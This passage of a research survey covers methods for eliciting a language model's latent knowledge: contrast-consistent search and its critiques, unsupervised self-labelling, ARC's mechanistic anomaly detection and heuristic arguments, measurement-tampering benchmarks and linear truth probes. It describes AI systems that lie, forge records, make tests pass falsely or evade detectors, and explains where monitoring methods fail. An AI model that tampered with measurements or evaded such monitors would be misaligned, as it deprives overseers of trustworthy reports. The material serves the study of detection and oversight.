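$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the probability of "yes" equals one minus the probability of "no". The other part is the confidence term, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
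|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained without the confidence term could output 0.5 for everything and have zero loss, and one trained without the consistency term could label both versions false. In the first row of the table, the final average is $(0.9+0.8)/2=0.85$, so the probe's answer is "yes".

The loss contains no correct answers, so training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the better result, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy. They also describe a way to determine the direction without labels, in principle, using conjunctions of statements.

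### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) and ten datasets. The questions covered facts, common sense, the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, how a story ends, and whether one sentence follows from another. In each dataset, the two possible answers were correct equally often. Their averages exclude T0 because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

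CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for direct answering. Direct answering took whichever answer the model gave the higher probability, after the threshold was shifted so that half the predictions came out each way. A probe trained on correct labels got 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct answering and the probe. T5 accounts for more than half of the average gain, rising from 58.8% to 71.5%, while RoBERTa did slightly worse with CCS than with direct answering. GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the left-to-right design of today's chatbots, reached just 61.7%.

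Some results suggested that the probes had found something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it can't merely have learned which answer word was more often right in one dataset. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with accuracy varying by about 3 points between prompts instead of 6.

Latent knowledge matters most when a model's answers are wrong, so Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, expecting the models to keep answering wrongly. Most didn't, so UnifiedQA was the only real test. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

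A footnote in the paper considerably weakens this apparent evidence of latent knowledge. A prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the model may have done worse simply because the text was unfamiliar. The result also depends on where the probe reads. CCS held up on UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question, but on the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as that of the direct answers. None of the experiments tested a model that had a reason to lie, which Burns and colleagues left to future work.

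### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

The argument for CCS depends on truth being one of very few features that satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the question satisfies it equally well. The proof takes only a few lines:

- Pick any feature $h(q)$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It could be whether the question has an even number of words.
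- Define a probe with $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$.
- The consistency term is $[h(q)-(1-(1-h(q)))]^2=[h(q)-h(q)]^2=0$.
- One of $h(q)$ and $1-h(q)$ is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 too.
- The final average is $\tfrac12[h(q)+h(q)]=h(q)$.

This probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers every question by counting the words.

A second theorem turns any probe into one that follows an arbitrary feature. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the feature, the construction replaces each of its two probabilities with one minus that probability. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which moves the final average from 0.85 to 0.15 and flips the answer. The consistency term stays at 0.01, but the confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original loss is slightly biased towards low probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues remove this bias first, so the total loss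 stays exactly the same.

Like ARC's counterexamples, these theorems show that a bad solution exists, not that training will find it. A linear probe may not even be able to compute the number of words from the activations. But the theorems show that if CCS finds the truth, the loss alone can't be the reason. Something else, such as the model, the prompt or the way the probe is trained, must make truth easier to find than the alternatives.

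### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to see which features CCS picks out in practice. They used three of the original datasets and three models: T5, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They also tested two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters.

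The crudest test added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On Chinchilla, accuracy at judging the reviews dropped to 50% for all three methods. PCA and k-means had learned to distinguish the two added words instead. The results for CCS depended on its random starting values, and a substantial number of its probes separated the two words perfectly.

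No real dataset looks like that, so another test used a character called Alice. The prompt describes her as an expert whom everyone copies, gives a review, and adds that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, again at random. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion and depended little on the review. With the instruction-tuned model, the effect was this clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

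Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only be detecting whether two words in the prompt match, since "positive" or "negative" appears once as Alice's view and once as the proposed answer. This explanation fits the result just as well as the one feared from a human simulator, that the probe is picking up a simulated person's beliefs.

A subtler version avoids that problem. Alice never gives her view of the text in question, but earlier examples in the prompt show her answering correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while doing well on everything else. PCA and k-means, which lack CCS's extra logical condition, mostly classified the company texts correctly.

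The choice of prompt affected the probes' accuracy even without any planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally. One can pick the best prompt by looking at the correct answers, but someone using an unsupervised method doesn't have them.

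### How much the loss contributes

Burns and colleagues also tried dropping the logical loss. They took the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair, ran PCA on the differences, and used the top direction as the classifier. This classifier was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for CCS. When they instead searched for a direction along which the differences form two clusters, accuracy was 70.2%. The logical loss therefore added only about one percentage point, and nearly all the success came from pairing "yes" with "no".

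Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agree on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They take this as evidence that the consistency condition has little effect, since PCA doesn't use it.

That last step is a bit quick, because PCA on contrast pairs rewards something very similar. Suppose a direction gives scores $a$ and $b$ to the two halves of a pair, each averaging zero over the dataset after normalisation. The variance that PCA maximises is

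$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=E[a^2]+E[b^2]-2E[ab].$$

The squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term helps when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. So it's not very surprising that the two methods agree. Their agreement doesn't vindicate CCS, though, because it only means both methods search for whatever differs most sharply between the halves of the pairs.

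### Can coherence single out the truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already found that CCS probes can pick up a distracting feature that nobody added to the data on purpose. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss, 0.003 to 0.013, but were only 50–57% accurate. At two of the three layers, they had learned to recognise negation. At one of these, the average output was 0.990 for the positive sentences and 0.012 for the negated ones, although only about half of each were true.

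Normalisation was supposed to prevent this. The published figures come from a probe with a small hidden layer, which can exploit differences that remain after subtracting the averages. A linear probe might be less prone to this failure. However, Levinstein and Herrmann report similar failures across a variety of set-ups, and they expect the main difficulty to remain even with better normalisation.

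Their main objection is that plenty of properties besides truth obey the laws of probability. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

$$\Pr(x\wedge P)+\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P)=1.$$

If $P$ is "most people believe it", a probe for "true and commonly believed" and a probe for "commonly believed" alone are both coherent. Requiring a probe to obey all the axioms of probability would eliminate some candidates but leave many besides truth.

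One defence, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model may have only a handful of features that behave like truth, such as what is true and what people think is true. Researchers could then list all the candidates and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. This would take far less information than training a probe from scratch. In the best case, where each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels could identify the right one among 1,024.

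Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A language model can predict internet text more easily if it represents what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe, and each of these sets of beliefs could pass for truth under a consistency test.

A short list wouldn't solve the whole problem either. Labels would rule out Alice but not the human simulator, which is right wherever people can check. We could test questions that nobody can answer, where a feature for human opinion should sit near 50% while a feature for the model's own knowledge might be close to 0% or 100%. CCS is badly suited to this comparison because its training tends to remove uncertainty. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's actual degree of belief.

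### Labels that predict one another

Later work still searched for coherent answers, but it searched over labels instead of activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model (one not yet fine-tuned into an assistant) labels a whole dataset by itself. Researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

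ICM looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label on example $x_i$. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is higher when the model assigns a high probability to each example's label, given all the other examples with their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

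Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the other is about whether writing correct code or cheating on software tests is. Logic only requires one "true" in each pair. But a model shown the claim favouring honesty labelled "true" will predict "true" for the claim favouring correct code, because both fit its concept of harmlessness. This also tends to settle which side is labelled "true" and which "false", something CCS leaves open.

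Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It begins with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labeled examples, and repairs any resulting contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score, and may also keep one that lowers it, with a probability that shrinks as the search continues. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. This lets the search recover from early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

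The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues initially suspected a mistake. They reran the experiment with the correct labels deleted from the file, and one of them replicated it in separate code.

| Task | CCS | Fine-tuning on ICM labels | Fine-tuning on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
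| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's ratings) |

The comparison with CCS is a little unfair, because CCS reads the activations of a fixed model while ICM retrains the model. ICM also did well on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators correctly identified the man's post 60% of the time. ICM was right about 80% of the time, the same as when the model was trained on correct labels.

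Wen and colleagues then used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. They had the pretrained model label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on those labels, and trained the assistant to get high scores. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, as scored by Anthropic's own reward model for Claude Opus 4. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a separate summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 that beat its human-supervised counterpart.

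ICM can only bring out concepts that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by asking for the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The opposite problem, where the model has a salient concept but it is the wrong one, is more worrying for eliciting latent knowledge. ICM relies on the probabilities a model gives to words. Burns and colleagues had deliberately avoided these probabilities because they reflect what people would write. If a set of labels followed popular belief, each label could be just as easy to predict from the others as in a set that followed the truth.

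### What made the self-labelling work

Much simpler methods get most of the same benefit. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) analyzed ICM's components on the same datasets. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the improvement that comes from showing it many examples with correct labels. The examples apparently show the model what the task is, even when the labels are random. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples for the next round, and making them logically consistent, recovered 83–100% of the improvement.

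They also found that the consistency rule in the TruthfulQA experiment leaked information about the truth, because it required two answers to a question to share a label exactly when their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the possible answers include London and Rome. If the model is sure that London is wrong, the rule determines the labels of the other answers. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA therefore probably overstates what the model worked out unaided.

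ICM was hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. Other researchers reported similar trouble to them. Someone with no correct labels couldn't measure accuracy, so they wouldn't know when to stop. The advantage of correct labels also grows with more data. Going from about 2,000 training examples to about 30,000 added roughly ten percentage points with correct labels, but usually nothing with the simple unsupervised methods. With that much data, fine-tuning probably teaches the model new things as well as eliciting what it already knows.

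*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like this work. It treats debate, ICM, and the reuse of a model's own predictions as ways of finding the answers that are jointly most likely under the pretrained model. These are also the answers with the shortest description when the pretrained model is used as the code. Such methods should succeed when the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the data well.

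This has the same problem as ARC's complexity penalty. If human opinion is easier to predict than the truth on some question, the human simulator has the shortest description.

### Tests on less convenient data

Most datasets in this line of work make the task easier, because every question has a clear right answer, about half the items are true, and no other feature stands out more than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA and the repeated reuse of a model's own predictions, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. They didn't test ICM or any other method that fine-tunes the model.

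The first tests were of competing features. When the prompt for a maths problem said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the prompt had extra punctuation, and less than two when its tense was changed, presumably because the model represents those features less prominently.

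Results were worse on real political statements. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but every method except a weighted vote among many PCA directions gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

Unequal numbers of true and false items had been a known problem for CCS since August 2023, when *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* pointed out that all the original CCS experiments used balanced data. Canavan and colleagues found that, on maths problems, CCS and PCA got significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but did as well as usual or better when every one was wrong. This asymmetry is surprising because subtracting the averages should, in principle, have erased the difference between true and false in both cases.

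They also tried sequences of computer commands, where the task is to spot malicious ones and nearly all the training examples are safe, as they would be in practice. No unsupervised method got above an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an unrelated easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

One test covered questions without a right answer by mixing maths solutions with political value judgements. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none was much more confident about maths than about politics. The maths items accounted for less than 60% of the spread in scores, and equal confidence would give about 50%. The test is rather artificial, since some methods simply told the two datasets apart.

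Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a probe on the CCS loss together with labels from the easy task, hoping the labels would exclude irrelevant features. They also combined many unsupervised probes, in case at least one tracked the truth. Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither helped reliably.

Researchers could see these failures only because they knew the answers to the test questions. Someone using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no known answers to check it against, and might not find out that it had stopped working until it failed badly.

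## Checking whether an answer arose for the usual reasons

Contrast-consistent search and its successors try to pick out the truth from everything else a model represents. In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center turned to a question that might be easier, which is whether a prediction has its usual cause inside the network. Suppose people have collected situations in which the cameras show a diamond and they are sure the diamond is really there. In a new situation, the predictor again forecasts a diamond on camera, but the cause of that forecast may differ from the cause in the trusted situations. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by Paul Christiano, describes mechanistic anomaly detection, the search for cases where the cause is different.

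The method is attractive because nobody has to find the concept "diamond" among the predictor's own concepts, which is where many of ARC's earlier proposals failed. Its drawback is that it can warn people that something unusual lies behind a forecast but doesn't tell them what, such as that a thief has taken the diamond.

### Two causes for the same picture

A video of a diamond is a very specific pattern across millions of pixels. The views from different cameras have to match, and the stone has to look the same from one moment to the next. A network wouldn't produce this by accident, so there should be an explanation in terms of its weights and inputs. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement, light reflects off them in the same way from frame to frame, and the cameras record that light.

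Suppose a thief replaces the camera feed with a recording. The predicted video is the same, but the usual explanation doesn't apply because the cameras no longer record light from the diamond. The explanation also fails if the thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture then stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. The explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. The diamond normally persists because it withstands small disturbances, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance designed to leave no difference. ARC suspects it may be impossible to steal the diamond and keep it on camera for the normal reason.

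To state the problem generally, let $f(x)$ be some number computed from the model's output on input $x$, such as a score for whether the predicted video shows a diamond. Let $D$ be the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to find how much of

$$f(x^*)-E_D[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. Here a strange input is fine if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking input is suspicious if the model doesn't.

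Christiano hoped that this would also catch a model that answers honestly during training only because honesty serves some other goal, but lies once lying serves that goal better. For early experiments, he recommended using backdoors, where researchers train a model to behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. They then test whether a detector that has seen only clean inputs can recognise the triggered ones. Because the researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, they can easily check whether the detector works.

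### Assuming independence and correcting for correlations

All of this depends on what counts as an "explanation". Requiring a proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that diamonds tend to stay where they are. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed using heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic argument works from the structure of the thing it describes, as a proof does, but it gives only a best estimate, which people can revise when they notice more structure.

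The basic step is the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, the default estimate is

$$E[XY]\approx E[X]\,E[Y].$$

The paper illustrates this with a small circuit whose first estimate is 30/64 and whose true value is 2/8. The following circuit, which has the same two values, takes three random bits, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Gate $A$ is on when $z_1\neq z_3$ and at least one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 1. Gate $B$ is on when $z_1\neq z_3$ and at least one of $z_2$ and $z_3$ is 1. The quantity being estimated is the probability that exactly one gate is on.

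1. The condition $z_1\neq z_3$ holds half the time, and the other condition for each gate holds three quarters of the time. Assuming independence, each gate is on with probability 3/8. Assuming that the gates are independent too, exactly one is on with probability $2\cdot\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac58=\tfrac{30}{64}$, or about 0.47.
2. Someone notices that both gates need $z_1\neq z_3$, so half the time neither is on. In the other half, each is on with probability 3/4. Treating them as independent within that half gives $\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{12}{64}$, or about 0.19.
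3. Someone else notices that when $z_1\neq z_3$, one of those two bits must be 1, so the gates are never both off. Each is off a quarter of the time, so exactly one is on half the time. The estimate becomes $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{16}{64}$, or 0.25, which is exactly right.

With three bits, trying all eight inputs would be quicker. With a large network, the usual alternative is to sample inputs at random, but this hardly works for rare events. Telling a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$ would take about $2^{256}$ samples, while we might be able to distinguish them with a heuristic argument based only on the network's structure.

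Presuming independence can also give badly wrong answers. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, but treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+1$ is prime" as independent leads to the conclusion that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a program that would take any set of heuristic arguments and return a sensible estimate, without accepting spurious arguments. They listed six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no program with all six. Their best attempt, which tracks chosen correlations through a circuit, often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

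### From an explanation to an alarm

Suppose ARC had such explanations, and one of them listed the separate reasons why the diamond looks safe in training. Nobody has labelled the reasons as good or bad, but if people choose the training situations carefully, they may be confident that all the bad reasons together account for no more than some small share $\varepsilon$ of the cases. The detector can then discard any group of reasons whose total share is at most $\varepsilon$. If discarding one of these groups leaves the new case unexplained, the detector raises the alarm.

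Here is how this works with invented shares and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of training cases | Can the detector discard it? | Alarm in a new case of this kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | No | No |
| The vault stops a thief | 4.99% | No | No |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |

If the training cases contain no attempted thefts, the share for stopping a thief falls to zero, and a clever defence sets off the same alarm as tampering. This is a serious limitation, because people would want a powerful AI partly for solutions nobody has seen before.

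ARC's tentative remedy was to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, or when the vault stops a thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake both readings, so they agree even though the diamond isn't safe. The detector would therefore look for the earliest point that the causes of the two readings share. Whether this works depends on exactly how explanations behave, so ARC mostly set the idea aside until it had those details.

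### Testing for faked measurements

Other researchers have worked on the problem without a theory of explanation. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets that test whether a detector can tell a good outcome from faked evidence of one. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements. All the measurements are positive in both real and fake positives, but the outcome is good only in the real ones.

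| Dataset | Measurements | A fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs that change the contents of a vault | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed contents include "Diamond" | The robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and altered functions fake the other two readings |
| GPT-4's stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI forges the website and the records |
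| Instructions for rewriting a text under certain conditions | Whether the new text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The last condition doesn't hold, but other instructions add all three |
| Computer functions with test cases | Whether each test passes | A function meant to add two numbers returns twice the first, and the tests are 1+1 and 2+2 |

The detector's training data include a trusted set of easy examples, where the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set with no ground-truth labels. Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. They then tried different ways of turning it into a detector and scored each by its AUROC for distinguishing real positives from fake ones.

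The most successful method overall, probing for evidence of tampering, relies on failed attempts at tampering. If two measurements are positive and the third is negative, something has probably interfered. The probe learns to separate these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that fooled every sensor. Another method trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives will look less like the trusted examples than real positives do. A third removes the direction in the activations that encodes "all measurements are positive", then trains a probe on the trusted set using the activations that remain.

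The fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, is closest to ARC's idea. The model learns to predict individual measurements from all the data, but it learns to predict the overall verdict from data that leaves out the untrusted examples where every measurement is positive. If the network has one internal variable for "the diamond is there" and others for tampering, the verdict might come to depend only on the first.

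On the diamond programs, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, and comparing trusted with untrusted positives reached 0.91. Exclusion fine-tuning reached 0.89, but a version that left out the untrusted positives reached 0.90, so the intended mechanism probably wasn't responsible for the score. The paper inconsistently describes the best methods as both close to a probe trained on the true labels and not close to it.

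The other datasets were harder. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but fell well short of the probe with true labels, which was nearly perfect. Training on trusted examples alone could rank fakes above real positives there. On the rewritten texts, probing for evidence of tampering also beat the simple baselines but didn't come close to the probe with true labels. On computer functions, no method improved on the baselines. One likely reason is that an innocent mistake can make a function fail some tests and pass others, so inconsistent measurements aren't evidence of tampering in this dataset.

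Even the diamond result may be weak evidence about understanding. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the detectors did about as well as before. This suggests the detectors mostly used patterns in the programs, which were assembled from 105 templates, rather than the model's existing knowledge of code. Also, nothing in the experiments tried to evade detection, as an AI might if its training rewarded evasion.

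*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up from the same team in December 2023, argues that tampering should still be easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general, because failed attempts leave evidence and faked measurements agree for a different reason from genuine ones. The team couldn't define this structure precisely enough to tell whether a given dataset has it. A commenter on the post objected that training an AI against a detector also trains it to avoid detection. The reply was that tampering might be so distinct inside the model that a fixed detector would keep working, but these datasets are also fixed, so they can't test this.

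### Outlier scores on activations

A simpler approximation is to record a model's activations on trusted examples and measure how far new activations are from them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested many such scores in 2024. One of the best was the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(a)=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)},$$

where $a$ is the new list of activations, $\mu$ is the average over the trusted examples, and $\Sigma$ records how the trusted activations vary together. The distance counts a deviation more heavily where the trusted activations barely vary. If one activation typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated one by 10, a shift of 5 contributes a distance of 5 in the first case and only 0.5 in the second.

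The test models answer correctly when the prompt includes a character called Alice and use an unreliable rule when the character is Bob. In EleutherAI's first experiments, a detector fitted only on Alice's easy questions flagged Bob's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95. But it could do this just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice. The later experiments therefore used sixteen names for each kind of character, with different names in the trusted and test examples. This made detection harder on most of the datasets, and much harder on some.

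With the new names, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87 on the model Mistral 7B. The average was 0.94 for a score that also used the unlabelled test examples, by finding directions in which they varied more than the trusted ones. This score needs a batch of untrusted cases, so it suits a company that can collect mistakes and gradually improve its detector, but not one that has to stop the first theft.

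*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) also tested a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, on which the same batch score averaged only 0.79. Detection was easier on Llama's arithmetic datasets. On the rest, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. The data may have caused some of these failures. In one set of science questions, over 99% of the easy items were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so the detector's inputs changed greatly in a way that had nothing to do with Bob.

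The most relevant result concerns questions where Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer. As with the diamond, the output is identical and only its cause differs. The batch score still separated the two methods with an AUROC of 0.93 on Mistral. The score may reflect how the model represents Bob-like names rather than how it works out the answer, but it detected a difference that the answer alone doesn't show.

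EleutherAI also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much the final answer would change if some part of the network's activity were replaced. This comes closer to examining why the model gave its answer, but the best detector of this kind averaged 0.85 on Mistral without using the batch, slightly below the plain distance. It did help on one dataset where the plain distance did badly. Combining the two kinds of information brought no significant improvement. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may be useful where missing an anomaly would do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better tests.

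### ARC's research after 2022

The idealised version still needed a definition of explanation, a way to turn explanations into alarms, and a way to find explanations in real networks. In 2022, Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. He was optimistic anyway, partly because in the hard examples he knew of, gradient descent couldn't learn an honest reporter even from correct labels, so every other approach might fail on them too.

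David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory for a little more than a year and became sceptical of it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of three posts from spring 2025, sets out what Matolcsi saw as the central challenges. The posts cover finding explanations, mechanistic anomaly detection, and estimating the probability of very rare behaviour. An ARC researcher replied that the series described the overall plan and the common objections well. The researcher thought the best case for the work was the intermediate goal of a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something.

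ARC has since concentrated on a narrower target. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, describes this target as predicting a network's behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by an ARC researcher, calls the underlying conjecture the Matching Sampling Principle. The conjecture is that for any network design and any desired precision, some method that works from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights.

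ARC has a method that beats sampling at estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, on random inputs drawn from a bell curve. The method starts from statistics that describe the distribution of inputs, such as averages, variances and correlations, and computes how each layer changes them, instead of running many inputs through the network. Including more of these statistics makes the estimate more accurate for most choices of weights.

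This is real progress on heuristic estimation, but it applies to networks with random weights. Training puts structure into a network, and any dangerous behaviour would be part of that structure. ARC plans to watch training, record structure as it appears, and use it to correct the estimate, much as noticing the shared condition corrected the estimate for the circuit. Developers could then estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, even if no sample had contained one, and train the model to lower that estimate. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into a correction.

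Some of the remaining obstacles are computational. An explanation may exist but take too long to find, and two mechanisms may differ in ways that no efficient test can detect. Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* addressed the second problem in December 2022. Cryptography suggests a particularly bad case, since most cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, which is another reason ARC wants to watch training.

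Other obstacles are conceptual, and more computing power wouldn't remove them. ARC has no clear definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, except that it must never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. It also doesn't know what form information about structure should take. Mechanistic anomaly detection is in the weakest position. According to ARC's later account, nobody has stated the idea of a good result "for the wrong reasons" as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the account's author had no idea how a detector would work. Some colleagues are still optimistic, but the plan now lists anomaly detection as optional, and ARC has mostly put it on hold while it works on explaining why models achieve a low loss.

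## Probes trained on easy questions and tried on hard ones

Unlike an anomaly detector, a probe trained with labels can supply the right answer. People collect questions they can answer with confidence, train the probe to read those answers from the model's activations, and use it on questions they can't check. This is ARC's baseline strategy from 2021 with a very simple reporter. A linear probe is far too small to contain a model of a human observer, so it can only pick out something the language model has already computed. It therefore can't be the human simulator ARC originally described, but it could still pick out the language model's own representation of what people believe.

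### How to train a linear probe

Let $h$ be the list of activations at one layer and one token. The probe's score is

$$s=w\cdot h+b,$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant that sets the boundary. A positive score means "true".

Researchers have to decide where in the model to read $h$. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Their prompt to LLaMA-2-13B ended by asking whether the false statement "Chicago is in Canada" was true. They then replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the statement true, and copied activations from that run into the original, one layer and token at a time. Three groups of activations made the model more likely to answer "true": those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those at the last position, where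 the model produces its answer. Marks and Tegmark chose to read from the end of the statement, because the model seemed to summarise the whole sentence there. They used the full stop rather than the last word, since activations at the last word sometimes mostly reflected the word itself.

A simpler method is to pick the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart, relative to the spread within each group. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B this way in *Truth is Universal*. Each $h$ at that layer has 4,096 numbers.

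There are two common ways to find $w$. Difference-in-means sets $w$ to the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. Logistic regression turns each score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low ones.

Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 2 higher when a statement is true, and both are 4 higher when the statement is about chemistry rather than geography.

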